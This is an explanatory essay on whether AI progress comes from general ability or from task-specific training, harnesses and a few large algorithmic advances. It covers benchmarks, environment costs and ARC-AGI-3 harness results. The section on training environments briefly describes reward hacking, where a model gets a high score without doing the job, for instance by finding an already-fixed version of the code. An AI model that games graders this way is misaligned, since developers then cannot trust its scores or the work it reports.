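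Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for why models improve at many tasks together. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" explanation, developers have to work on each ability separately, and they work on many because customers want them. Both would produce roughly the same benchmark scores. Epoch sees slight evidence for the contingent explanation in the fact that Anthropic's work on programming did not make its models equally good at advanced mathematics. It considers the large sums developers spend on task-specific practice stronger evidence, but not conclusive, since such practice might also help with other tasks.

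One way to decide between them would be to test models on something unusual that their developers had not prepared them for, then see whether the scores followed the common factor. This is hard for outsiders, who don't know what is in the training data. In a more convincing, controlled experiment, researchers could train several copies of a model on different subjects and test each copy on every subject.

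### Uneven profiles

Comparing models with people shows differences that are harder to see when comparing models with each other. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and advanced science questions very hard, while for many models the reverse has been true. For this reason, a statistical analysis from August 2026 placed models and people on four separate scales instead of one. On science questions, the best models did much better than experts in the field.

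| Test | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 94.6% | 81.2% |
| WMDP, hazardous biology | 87.5% | 60.5% |
| WMDP, hazardous chemistry | 80.9% | 43.3% |

The same analysis placed the best models between average people and human experts on abstract puzzles. On long practical tasks, such as substantial programming jobs, the models did about as well as a skilled non-specialist. Yet on GPQA Diamond, such a person scores 22%, slightly worse than guessing, while the models score more than 70 points higher.

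The estimates are rough. The analysis had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently. Newer models may already have passed some of these human scores. The lead in science may reflect breadth of recall more than research ability, according to the analysis.

Uneven skills across subjects are evidence against the idea that one ability sets a model's level in every subject. They are weaker evidence against the idea that one learning method is enough, because the same method could produce very different levels of skill if the training data contained millions of pages about chemistry but few detailed records of people completing a long project. An uneven profile may therefore be better evidence of what people have written down than of how many learning methods a mind needs.

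### Scoring the old debate

In 2023 a pseudonymous blogger reviewed the collected debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky and scored predictions that later events had provided evidence about. The scores depended on whose view would have left a believer less surprised by what happened. Five predictions seemed fairly clear.

| Question | Yudkowsky's view | Hanson's view | Who was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
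| Was Cyc a promising approach? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Would AI or brain emulation come first? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, on weak evidence |
| Could AIs easily share what they had learned? | No | Yes, as designs became standard | Hanson |
| Would improvements to one AI's design spread to others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
| Did progress depend more on algorithms or on computing power? | Algorithms | Computing power and content | Hanson |

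The blogger concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall, but readers disputed several of the scores.

Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008. The blogger cited as evidence against this the rapid growth in the computation used for training, which had doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020. One reader replied that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from modern research papers than from modern chips. Another pointed out that training a model takes far more computation than running it, and that some language models already ran on laptops. The blogger answered that those models were much weaker than the best ones and could not keep learning. Still, a mind that needs little computation to run may be possible even if the only known way to find its weights requires a lot.

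Readers also disagreed about whether AIs can share knowledge. The blogger cited cases where engineers had combined image models by averaging their weights or connected a language model to a vision model. Some readers sided with Yudkowsky on this point, because developers mostly trained each new system from scratch and averaging generally requires networks with a common starting point. However, a model can learn from another model's outputs, as DeepSeek's final model did by imitating the company's separate expert models. Developers can now transfer knowledge between systems quite easily through examples, but less easily through weights. This is closer to Hanson's prediction, though the networks' internal representations can differ, as Yudkowsky expected.

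The blogger found two further questions too unclear to score. One was how much an AI needs the knowledge people have accumulated. AlphaGo Zero had done without it, but GPT-4 had learned from a large share of everything people have written. One reader scored this question for Hanson, arguing that the most useful systems of 2023 relied heavily on imitating people and mostly did not create new knowledge. The point about new knowledge has weakened as developers have added more reinforcement learning, but models such as o3 still start by training on human text.

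It was also unclear whether a simple design could produce broad ability. Yudkowsky later said that GPT-3 had a simpler architecture and generalised more widely than even he had argued, so reality was further from Hanson's position than his own position was. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo similarly wrote, in a comment on Yudkowsky's AlphaGo Zero post, that GPT-2 and GPT-3 used an ordinary transformer and a lot of computation, beat many kinds of specialised programs without extra training for each task, and improved substantially just by getting bigger.

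The blogger looked for a clear prediction of this kind by Yudkowsky in the debate and found none. Yudkowsky had said that an AI with human-level ability in a field like biology would also have to be able to learn many other jobs, but a system that broad can still be complicated. He had also said that only a few insights were missing, but a few insights can lead to a complicated machine, as the simple principles of rocket flight lead to rockets with a great many parts.

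Another participant in these discussions argued that the success of language models contradicts Hanson and Yudkowsky in different ways, so it does not fit any position between their views. The core method fits in a few hundred lines of code and works for almost any subject, which is hard to reconcile with Hanson's expectation that engineers would have to build many separate tools. But it would produce nothing useful without a vast amount of human writing, which is a problem for Yudkowsky's hope that a good enough architecture could make most of that writing unnecessary.

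## Task-specific training and the software around the model

Besides training today's leading models on human writing, developers pay people to build simulated jobs on which a model can practise. They also surround the finished model with ordinary software that manages its memory and tools. People could be adding knowledge one subject at a time through the simulated jobs or the software, though nobody writes it out as logical statements the way Lenat's staff did.

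### How developers build practice

A *training environment* is a simulated task with an automatic score, on which a model can practise by reinforcement learning. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that build these environments. One of their examples is an imitation of Excel:

1. Programmers build a working copy of the spreadsheet program that a model can operate.
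2. Someone who knows the job writes a task, such as making a table of revenue by region from raw data, and prepares a correct answer.
3. The model attempts the task many times, and an automatic grader compares each result with the correct answer.
4. Reinforcement learning then favours whatever led to the better results.

One copy of a program like this can support hundreds of tasks, while a programming environment often has only one task. It might contain an earlier version of a software project with a known bug, along with tests that pass once the bug is fixed.

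Good graders are hard to write. The interviewees worried most about *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing the job. For example, it might find a later version of the project that already contains the fix. Closing such loopholes usually takes many attempts.

Tasks must also be the right difficulty, because common training methods compare several attempts at the same task. In a simplified version, a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and training favours attempts that score above the average. If one attempt in four succeeds, the average is 0.25, so the success is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below. If all four fail, their scores are the same and the model learns nothing from comparing them. At a success rate of 2%, 64 attempts have a 73% chance of including at least one success. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, and one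 said developers might drop a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. Someone therefore has to keep supplying harder tasks as the model improves.

One founder said that knowing the subject matters more than skill in machine learning when writing practice tasks. The expert systems of the 1970s also relied on specialists, but those behind MYCIN had to state the rules they used to reach a diagnosis. Someone who writes a practice task needs to supply only a goal and a way to recognise success, and the model can find its own method. But developers also buy worked examples, which do show the model how an expert proceeds.

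### What the practice costs

The prices below come from Barber and Denain, except the price of a simple website copy, which comes from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis.

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Contract with a laboratory | often six or seven figures per quarter |

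More than 35 companies were selling training environments when SemiAnalysis surveyed the market, and OpenAI had bought hundreds of website copies to train an agent that uses a browser. At the usual price of $20,000 each, 300 copies would cost $6 million.

In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had considered spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. That is five times Liu's estimate of Cyc's total cost. At $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy half a million tasks. But this was only a possible budget, and computation still costs far more. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

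### Patel's dilemma

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that this spending is hard to reconcile with a belief that AGI is close. He reasoned that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, there is little point in teaching them Excel and web browsing in advance, and if they won't, AGI isn't imminent. He noted that people don't have to practice with every piece of software they might use.

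Patel quoted the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compared the industry's purchases of expert work to a large-scale repeat of the expert-systems era. Millidge thought the need for this work implied that the models still lacked "the critical core of learning" that AGI must have. Patel saw the same lack in robotics. A person can learn to operate existing robots by remote control with very little practice, so the hardware is evidently good enough for useful work, but developers have to collect data in a thousand homes to teach robots to fold laundry.

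One reply is that training a model in a skill once is cheaper than having every copy learn it separately. If a skill takes 100 practice tasks at $3,000 each, including computation, the training costs $300,000. If each customer would otherwise spend $10 teaching its own copy, the developer breaks even at 30,000 customers. Above that number, teaching the model a skill such as browser use before selling it would be cheaper overall, even if the model could learn on the job.

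Patel accepted this for common tools, but thought people underestimate how much of a job depends on one company or workplace. He described a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looks like one. An AI researcher told her that this was a standard image-recognition problem and easy to train for. Patel answered that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the next small task would need another round of training. This is the stronger part of his argument, because such a skill has only one customer in the calculation above, so training for it centrally in advance would never pay.

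Patel's inference from what companies buy is weaker. Developers want revenue now, so an environment that helps sell a product this year can be worth buying even if next year's model won't need it. Patel also considered the reply that practice in programming and research will produce an automated AI researcher, which will then solve the learning problem. He found it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve it, and added that a laboratory with this plan wouldn't need to teach models to make PowerPoint slides. But a company can sell consultants a model that makes slides while it pursues automated research.

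A reader of the essay suggested that models might escape the dilemma without any new way of updating their weights. With enough varied environments, a model might acquire a general ability to work out what to do in an unfamiliar situation and keep notes for itself. A large group of AI agents could also notice which skills it lacked, build environments for them and train on those. A model might need a thousand times as much experience as a person, but thousands of copies could collect it at once. The reader admitted that this wouldn't work for something like winning a war, which nobody can practise a thousand times in parallel. Under this proposal, one process would produce all the separate skills on Patel's list, but it assumes that agents can build reliable graders, which is the step people find hardest.

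The AI researcher Andrew Ng gave a similar account of the work but drew a milder conclusion. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, he wrote that training on the public web made language models much more general than earlier, single-task systems. Once developers had used nearly all the open text, further progress became piecemeal. To improve a model in one area of finance or one programming language, a team may have to find or generate suitable text, remove duplicates and poor passages, and rewrite some of the rest. To teach it to use a browser, the team builds many environments for a narrow set of tasks. Ng pointed out that people have read and practised far less than these models, yet can adapt to a much wider range of work.

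Ng still expected rapid progress, because many small improvements add up and models generalise to some extent. This resembles Hanson's view of innovation, except that models learn from every subject's data through the same training method.

### Whether practice carries over

Developers need fewer environments if practice on one task also improves performance on others. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but improve other abilities less than other kinds of task do. A researcher in the same interviews wanted tasks that share skills, so that learning one helps with the next.

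In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues tested whether gains in mathematics carry over to other areas. They compared more than 20 publicly available models given extra training in reasoning. Most of those that had improved at mathematics showed little gain elsewhere. They then trained copies of one 14-billion-weight model on mathematics alone, using different methods. The gains from reinforcement learning carried over well to other kinds of task, while copies that learned by imitating written solutions often lost some of their general abilities.

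The second experiment is more informative, because the copies began with the same weights and studied the same subject. It suggests that transfer depends on how a model learns as well as on what it studies. Money spent on practice could therefore produce more general ability than the same money spent on worked examples. But the copies studied only mathematics, so the experiment doesn't show that practice with expense reports would help with anything else.

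A less controlled comparison comes from puzzle games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on it in July 2026, almost four times the previous record of 7.8%. ARC Prize, which runs the test, attributed the improvement to better reasoning. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the gain over Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. In one game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8.

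Ning thinks this pattern fits training on genre-specific data. Such training was possible because the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public before Anthropic developed Opus 5. But Anthropic has not explained the improvement, and Witness can't show what caused it. The two tests also use different games and scoring. Still, a model that had gained only a general ability to discover rules should have improved on both familiar and unfamiliar combinations.

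### Specialised and general models

If domain-specific training is essential, specialised models should beat general ones in their own fields. In 2024, Daniel Jeong and colleagues tested this in medicine by comparing seven language models adapted to medicine with the general models they were made from. When the prompt included three example questions, the medical version was clearly better in 12.1% of comparisons and clearly worse in 38.2%, with no clear difference in the rest. One plausible explanation is that the general models had already been trained on much of the same public material. These models are weak by current standards, but the comparison isolates the effect of medical training better than most product tests do.

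Recent results in law favour some specialisation. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for a benchmark in which a model must find facts across several documents and produce legal work. A model fails if it makes an important factual error, such as inventing a citation. OpenAI says that its general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed at more than twice the rate of Claude Fable 5.2, and that a version configured for lawyers scored higher still. "Configured" could mean extra training, or only instructions and tools, in which case the specialised part is in the software around the model.

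The difference is much larger in car repair. Partly (2026), which sells a model trained on repair data, reports that its system named the exact variant of 19 cars in 20, while the best general model named 4 in 20. Its lead in finding the exact replacement part was smaller, at 75% to 63%. Partly designed the comparison and has an interest in the result. Its system also used licensed manufacturers' data, while the general models had only the vehicle's identification number and the open web. The test shows that a system needs the relevant records, but it gives little evidence about whether a general model with the same records would need special training.

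Specialised design can also make a system small. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with only 75 million weights, trained on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles introduced in Chollet's 2019 paper. Cognizant built the grids' two-dimensional layout into the model and added altered versions of the examples to the training data. Training and testing took just over four hours on one chip. The model scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 but only about 17% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% and 95.8% respectively, though Cognizant and ARC Prize may not have used the same puzzles. The built-in structure saved a great deal of computation, but the model's skill did not extend far beyond the puzzles it had trained on.

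### How a harness works

A *harness* is the ordinary software around a model that manages its memory, tools and repeated attempts. A language model on its own only turns text into more text. To let it repair a computer program, a simple harness repeats four steps:

1. Send the model the goal and a record of what has happened so far.
2. Read the command that the model produces.
3. Run the command and add the result to the record.
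4. Stop if the model reports that it has finished or the budget runs out.

In 2025 researchers at Princeton and Stanford released mini-SWE-agent, an open-source harness of this kind. Its developers count about 100 lines of Python for the agent and about 100 more to connect it to a model and run its commands. At 45 characters a line, that is about 9 kilobytes, the same as Karpathy's training program. With strong models of that year, it fixed roughly two thirds of the bugs in a standard test drawn from real software projects, although the harness contained no information about any of them.

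This count leaves out the Python libraries that the harness uses, and commercial products need much more code for things like permissions, security and the user interface. The count also shows only that a small harness can be enough for one kind of work. But a file this size could hold very little knowledge of law, medicine or programming, so nearly all of the combined system's subject knowledge must be elsewhere.

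### One model, two scores

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two sets of ARC-AGI-3 scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which give an unusually clear measure of how much a harness can matter. The table covers four of the six levels of reasoning effort in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
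| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best scores with the two harnesses, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of effort. At maximum effort, the gap between the harnesses is 35.9 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with no extra reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

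With the Standard harness, Astra chooses which notes to carry forward as it plays. If it doesn't record that one object controls another, it may have to work this out again. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation gets long, the adapter replaces earlier parts with a shorter version (*compaction*). On the games solved with both setups, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster.

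Neither of these features contains a game's rules or a strategy for playing it. OpenAI uses both for the same purpose in ChatGPT conversations and in Codex, its programming product. The gap therefore measures the value of keeping useful context rather than the value of built-in puzzle knowledge.

OpenAI had already tested these features on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and compacting old material raised the score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens.

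With the same two features, Sol scored 38% and the later model, Astra, scored almost 100%, although ARC Prize tested Astra on a different set of games. Better memory let each model use more of its ability, but the features can't explain why Astra did so much better than Sol. Most of that improvement must come from the model's weights. We can't tell from the harness comparison whether those weights reflect a general skill at discovering rules or a lot of practice on similar games.

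According to The Decoder, ARC Prize left company-specific features out of its official scores at the time so that it could compare all models under the same conditions. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. OpenAI objects that it trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so removing that reasoning tests them under conditions they weren't made for. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how well the harness matches the training. But the Standard harness also tests how well a model decides what to write down, which is a useful general ability.

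NVIDIA obtained a similar result with a more elaborate system. Its agent AVO combines a model with long-term memory, programming tools and a supervisor that can step in when progress stalls. Using Claude Opus 5, AVO scored 100% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3. NVIDIA (2026) compares this with the 30% that Opus 5 scored without AVO, but that figure comes from ARC Prize's non-public games, so the difference doesn't measure AVO's contribution exactly. The more relevant fact is that NVIDIA developed AVO to improve low-level programs that run on its chips, and says it changed only the scoring method and the tools for interacting with the games to use it on ARC-AGI-3.

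In one test, Astra made its own specialised tools. ARC Prize ran it in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat, one to predict patrols, and one to check its predictions against the game. Hanson expects a capable mind to use narrow tools like these, but nobody had to design them in advance, and Astra wrote new ones for each game.

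Adding components doesn't always help. ARC Prize (2026) reports that a winning entry in its 2026 competition had its best run with all the extra components switched off. Similarly, o3 succeeded in programming contests without the hand-designed strategy that o1-ioi had needed.

By 17 November 2026, ARC Prize listed models from three companies at or near the maximum score on ARC-AGI-3: GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from both the Standard and the Provider Adapter harness, so these scores alone don't show whether newer models no longer need the adapter.

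### Is the work per task falling?

Harnesses seem to need little task-specific work, at least for tasks that a computer can present as text and commands. The features that helped Astra were already in use for other purposes, and NVIDIA reports changing only AVO's connection to the task. The evidence on training is harder to interpret, because the price of a practice task may rise while the number of tasks needed to teach a skill falls.

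Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, predicted that the price laboratories pay per task would rise to a few thousand dollars within about a year. They expected each attempt at a task to use about 500,000 tokens soon, up from about 100,000 at the time. At $15 per million tokens, 64 attempts would cost $480, and using the task in five training runs would bring the total to $2,400. They reasoned that a developer spending this much on computation would waste much of it by training on a poor task that cost only $100 to make.

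Erdil and colleagues work for a company that builds environments, so they would benefit if customers agreed with their forecast. They also priced tokens at what xAI charged customers for Grok 4, which may be well above what computation costs a developer. Barber and Denain's later range of $200 to $2,000 is mostly below the forecast. Even if the forecast proves right, it covers the cost of one task, not the cost of teaching a model a whole job. Suppose one generation of models needs 1,000 tasks at $500 each to learn a job, and the next needs 100 at $2,000 each. The price of a task would quadruple, but the cost of teaching the job would fall from $500,000 to $200,000.

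A direct measurement would start with a list of unfamiliar jobs, chosen before anyone trained the models. For each generation, the developer would record the money and expert hours spent on examples, environments and harness changes until the model did each job to the same standard. The developer could also train two copies of a model, one without any environments for a particular field, and see how much worse that copy was in the field. If the gap between the copies shrank from one generation to the next, general training would be replacing task-specific work.

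Developers could collect such data, but they have commercial reasons not to publish it. Barber and Denain report that some developers build their own environments partly to keep their training priorities secret. The question can't be answered from total spending either, because a company that can teach each job more cheaply may then teach many more jobs.

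## How large individual discoveries have been

Outsiders can't see how much task-specific work goes into the newest models, but much of the research that improved text prediction up to 2023 is public. Researchers can therefore rebuild the old methods and measure how much each change improved prediction.

Researchers usually measure a change by its *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which a better method cuts the computation needed to reach the same performance. If one method needs 1,000 hours on a certain computer to reach a given loss and a better one needs 100, the gain is 10.

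In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models and estimated that the computation needed for the same performance fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, halving about every eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other estimates of the halving time, 6 months and 7.5 months. These estimates don't show how many discoveries produced the gain. A factor of 22,000 could come from one enormous advance, 14 doublings in efficiency, or about a hundred improvements of 10% each.

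### Testing one change at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to break the total into its parts. They used a test called an *ablation*, in which they trained a small transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one modern component with an older one, and compared how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss.

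| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A newer rule for updating the weights (AdamW instead of SGD) | 1.67 |
| A newer way to represent the position of each token | 1.44 |
| A newer activation function, which shapes each unit's output | 1.17 |
| A different schedule for the size of training steps | under 1.05 |

None of these changes doubled efficiency, and their effects overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading type of language model before 2017. The separate gains, including the one from switching from LSTM to transformer, multiply to 21.7-fold, but the measured total gain was 7.9-fold.

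They explain the difference with an analogy. A modern car fitted with a Ford Model T engine may run worse than the original Model T, because its other parts don't suit the engine. Someone who judged the modern engine by this test would give it too much credit. Removing one component from a finished network can likewise make that component seem more important than it is.

Gundlach and colleagues also included published estimates for three improvements they hadn't tested: factors of 3 for better training data, about 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into tokens, and 2 for *mixture of experts*, a design that uses only some of a network's weights for each token. These brought the combined gain to about 76, still roughly 290 times too small to explain the 22,000. The 22,000 estimate may be too high. In 2025 Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for which models appear in the data could reduce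 it about tenfold, though most of the gain would still be unexplained.

### Why the transformer's advantage grows

The small experiments relied on the assumption that a change helps equally at every scale. To check this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. They looked only at the part of the loss that better prediction could remove, since even a perfect predictor can't guess every word. Ten times as much computation cut that part by about 19% for transformers and 14% for LSTMs.

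This small difference compounds as the loss falls. On these figures, a transformer needs about 1,700 times as much computation to halve its avoidable loss, and an LSTM needs about 31,000 times as much, so each halving multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 18. In the experiments, the advantage grew from a factor of 7.9 at a fairly high loss to a factor of 29 at a lower one. By contrast, the changes made to transformers after 2017 improved efficiency by about the same factor at every size tested.

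The likely reason is that the two networks handle earlier text differently. An LSTM reads one token at a time and must fit everything it might need later into a fixed-size memory. A transformer can look back at any earlier token directly. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later ones. Larger models can use more of the earlier text, so the LSTM's memory limits them more. This may not be the whole explanation, because Gundlach and colleagues used passages of only 128 tokens.

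They found one other change whose value depends on scale. Kaplan's team had advised developers to spend most of any extra computation on larger networks. Developers with 100 times as much computation would make the network about 29 times as large and train it on 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that both should grow about equally, by roughly ten times each in this case, and trained a model called Chinchilla this way. The difference between the two rules is small at modest computing budgets but becomes large as budgets grow.

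Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these trends to a typical budget for a leading model in 2023.

| Change | Estimated gain in 2023 | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla's balance of text and network size | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes make up 88% of the reconstructed gain. The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply, so a factor of 100 counts twice as much as a factor of 10. If many small discoveries account for the whole gap between 3,360 and 22,000, the two changes still make up about 72% of the total.

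A single innovation this large is the kind of evidence that Hanson said could change his mind, but neither the transformer nor Chinchilla's rule is a clear example of a key insight. The transformer combined existing ideas, including attention, the mechanism for looking back at earlier tokens, which translation systems had used since 2014. That fits Hanson's remark that new architectures rearrange old ones, though this rearrangement produced a far larger gain than any later refinement. Chinchilla's rule corrected a mistake that Kaplan's team had made, partly because the networks it studied were too small. The correction required no new component.

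The transformer's advantage over the LSTM also grew gradually, because the same 2017 design became more valuable each year as developers' budgets increased. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. The efficiency of these models rises by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but is always twice that of ordinary transformers, so the yearly improvement by the second measure is zero. A smooth curve of efficiency gains can therefore come from one old discovery and a growing supply of chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this as weak evidence against projecting past algorithmic progress into the future.

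### How far the figures can be trusted

The largest model in these experiments had 29 million weights, while DeepSeek's largest has about 55,000 times as many. The 2023 budget is roughly 100,000 times the computation that Gundlach and colleagues used. If the difference between the LSTM and transformer trends were 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still matched the measurements at the low end, the total gain would be between 485 and 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the gain, so their large share of it is more certain than its total size.

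The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that researchers spent years learning to train large transformers but hardly studied large LSTMs. If researchers had studied both equally, LSTMs might have improved faster with scale, which would shrink the transformer's share.

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, which is a larger omission. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, found that improvements in data between 2019 and 2025 made more difference than improvements in the network and its training. They compared the design of GPT-2 with that of OLMo-2, a recent open model, and compared about 9 billion tokens of web pages linked from Reddit with much larger, newer collections. The newer collections use more sophisticated filters, in some cases a classifier trained to predict which text will improve a model. Patel and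 Han warn that it would be naive to conclude that the work on models hardly mattered.

The two results are consistent. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so Patel and Han's comparison excludes the switch to transformers, the largest change in Gundlach and colleagues' accounting. The four later changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested together made a transformer only 1.33 times as efficient. Between major architecture changes, better data may well have contributed more than better networks. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may be better data, and that a handful of scale-dependent changes may explain much of the rest.

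This partly favours Hanson, who expected content to matter more than design. However, a classifier that filters for useful text is also a general tool, because it can improve a model's knowledge of hundreds of subjects without anyone writing a rule for each one.

### Hanson's citation test

Hanson calls progress *lumpy* if a few large advances provide most of it. In March 2018, in the Overcoming Bias post *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, he proposed using citations to check whether AI is unusually lumpy. Important papers get more citations than minor ones, so a field with unusually large discoveries should have an unusually uneven distribution of citations. He quoted a review in *Science* reporting that most fields have nearly the same distribution once each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field and year. Hanson expected recent machine-learning papers to fit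 this pattern, but gave no figures for them.

He later told AI Impacts that even mathematics, which people associate with a few powerful results, has the same distribution as other fields, and that the most cited papers receive a relatively small fraction of all citations. In 2008 Filippo Radicchi and colleagues fitted a curve to this common distribution. On that curve, the top 1% of papers receive about 12% of the citations and the top 10% receive about 44%.

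Citation shares can't measure the size of a very large discovery, because a paper cites an earlier work only once, however much it relies on that work. If every paper in a field cites 30 works, no single work can receive more than a thirtieth of the citations, or about 3%. The transformer couldn't exceed that share even if it produced 72% of the gain in efficiency.

Actual citation counts show the same problem. The papers that introduced the transformer and Adam, the update rule that AdamW is based on, each have well over 100,000 citations. But AdamW's measured gain was 1.67, and the transformer's estimated gain in 2023 was 352. Adam is useful for almost every kind of neural network, so its citation count may depend more on how many people use it than on how much it helps each of them.

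Hanson noticed a related weakness soon after publishing the post. Researchers might cite a paper according to its rank within its field. For example, the three best discoveries might have values of 3, 2 and 1 in one field and 100, 10 and 1 in another. If the best paper in each field always got 60 citations, the second 30 and the third 10, the two fields would have identical citation counts. Hanson thought it would be surprising if researchers cited papers this way, and wanted clear evidence before accepting it. He also suggested that data on the value of patents might be more relevant.

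Such data existed, and they are less favourable to him. In 2000 F. M. Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff examined eight collections of inventions and innovations, and found that the top 10% of each earned between 48% and 93% of the total returns. Financial returns aren't the same as technical progress, and a tenth of all inventions is still a large number. But these figures don't fit the claim that most of the value comes from small improvements.

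A reader on Overcoming Bias objected that almost no progress in computing happens at universities, so academic citations don't measure it. Hanson answered that people who call recent progress lumpy point to published results, and his test covers those results. His answer was reasonable in 2018 but is weaker now that companies keep many of their methods secret.

Hanson also drew on the history of technology. He recalled a graph of the best locomotives since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps were a small fraction of the total improvement. He argued that one large advance, such as AlphaGo Zero, should barely change anyone's estimate of how lumpy AI is, just as one big earthquake is little evidence of how often big earthquakes happen. Two in a row would be stronger evidence. The transformer paper had appeared in June 2017, four months before the AlphaGo Zero paper, but nobody could yet measure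 how much the new architecture would help with a hundred thousand times more computation.

### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts looked more systematically for sudden jumps in the history of technology. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. For each new record, the researchers extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years of ordinary progress the record represented.

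Ten events clearly produced more than a century of progress at once. They include the first nuclear weapons, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Another five clearly produced between ten and a hundred years. Grace's best guess is that a further 48 produced at least ten years, but the earlier trends were too unclear to be sure.

About 32% of the trends had at least one large, clear jump, and such jumps accounted for an average of 14% of all progress. These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate count, which found big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%. Its author assumes for comparison that only a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would lower the figure to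 8%.

The size of a jump depends heavily on what people measure. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from about half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. But they weren't clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion, so a graph of cost may show no jump. Grace found more jumps in single features, such as the size of a ship, than in measures of overall performance or value.

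Neither of the two AI trends in the survey had a substantial jump. Chess programs improved so steadily that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 network that convinced many researchers to take up deep learning, was only a few years ahead of the trend on its main image-recognition test, and that trend was very short. So an idea can transform a field without producing a large jump in the first test scores.

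The survey supports a modest version of Hanson's view. Most progress in these trends came without a large jump, but large jumps are common enough that nobody should rule one out.

### An AI agent's first idea

A recent experiment produced an unusually complete record of the size of each improvement in a series. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had an AI agent try to improve the design of an unusual image-recognition network. Over ten weeks, the agent proposed and tested about 100 changes. For each one, it wrote the code, trained the network and kept the change only if accuracy rose.

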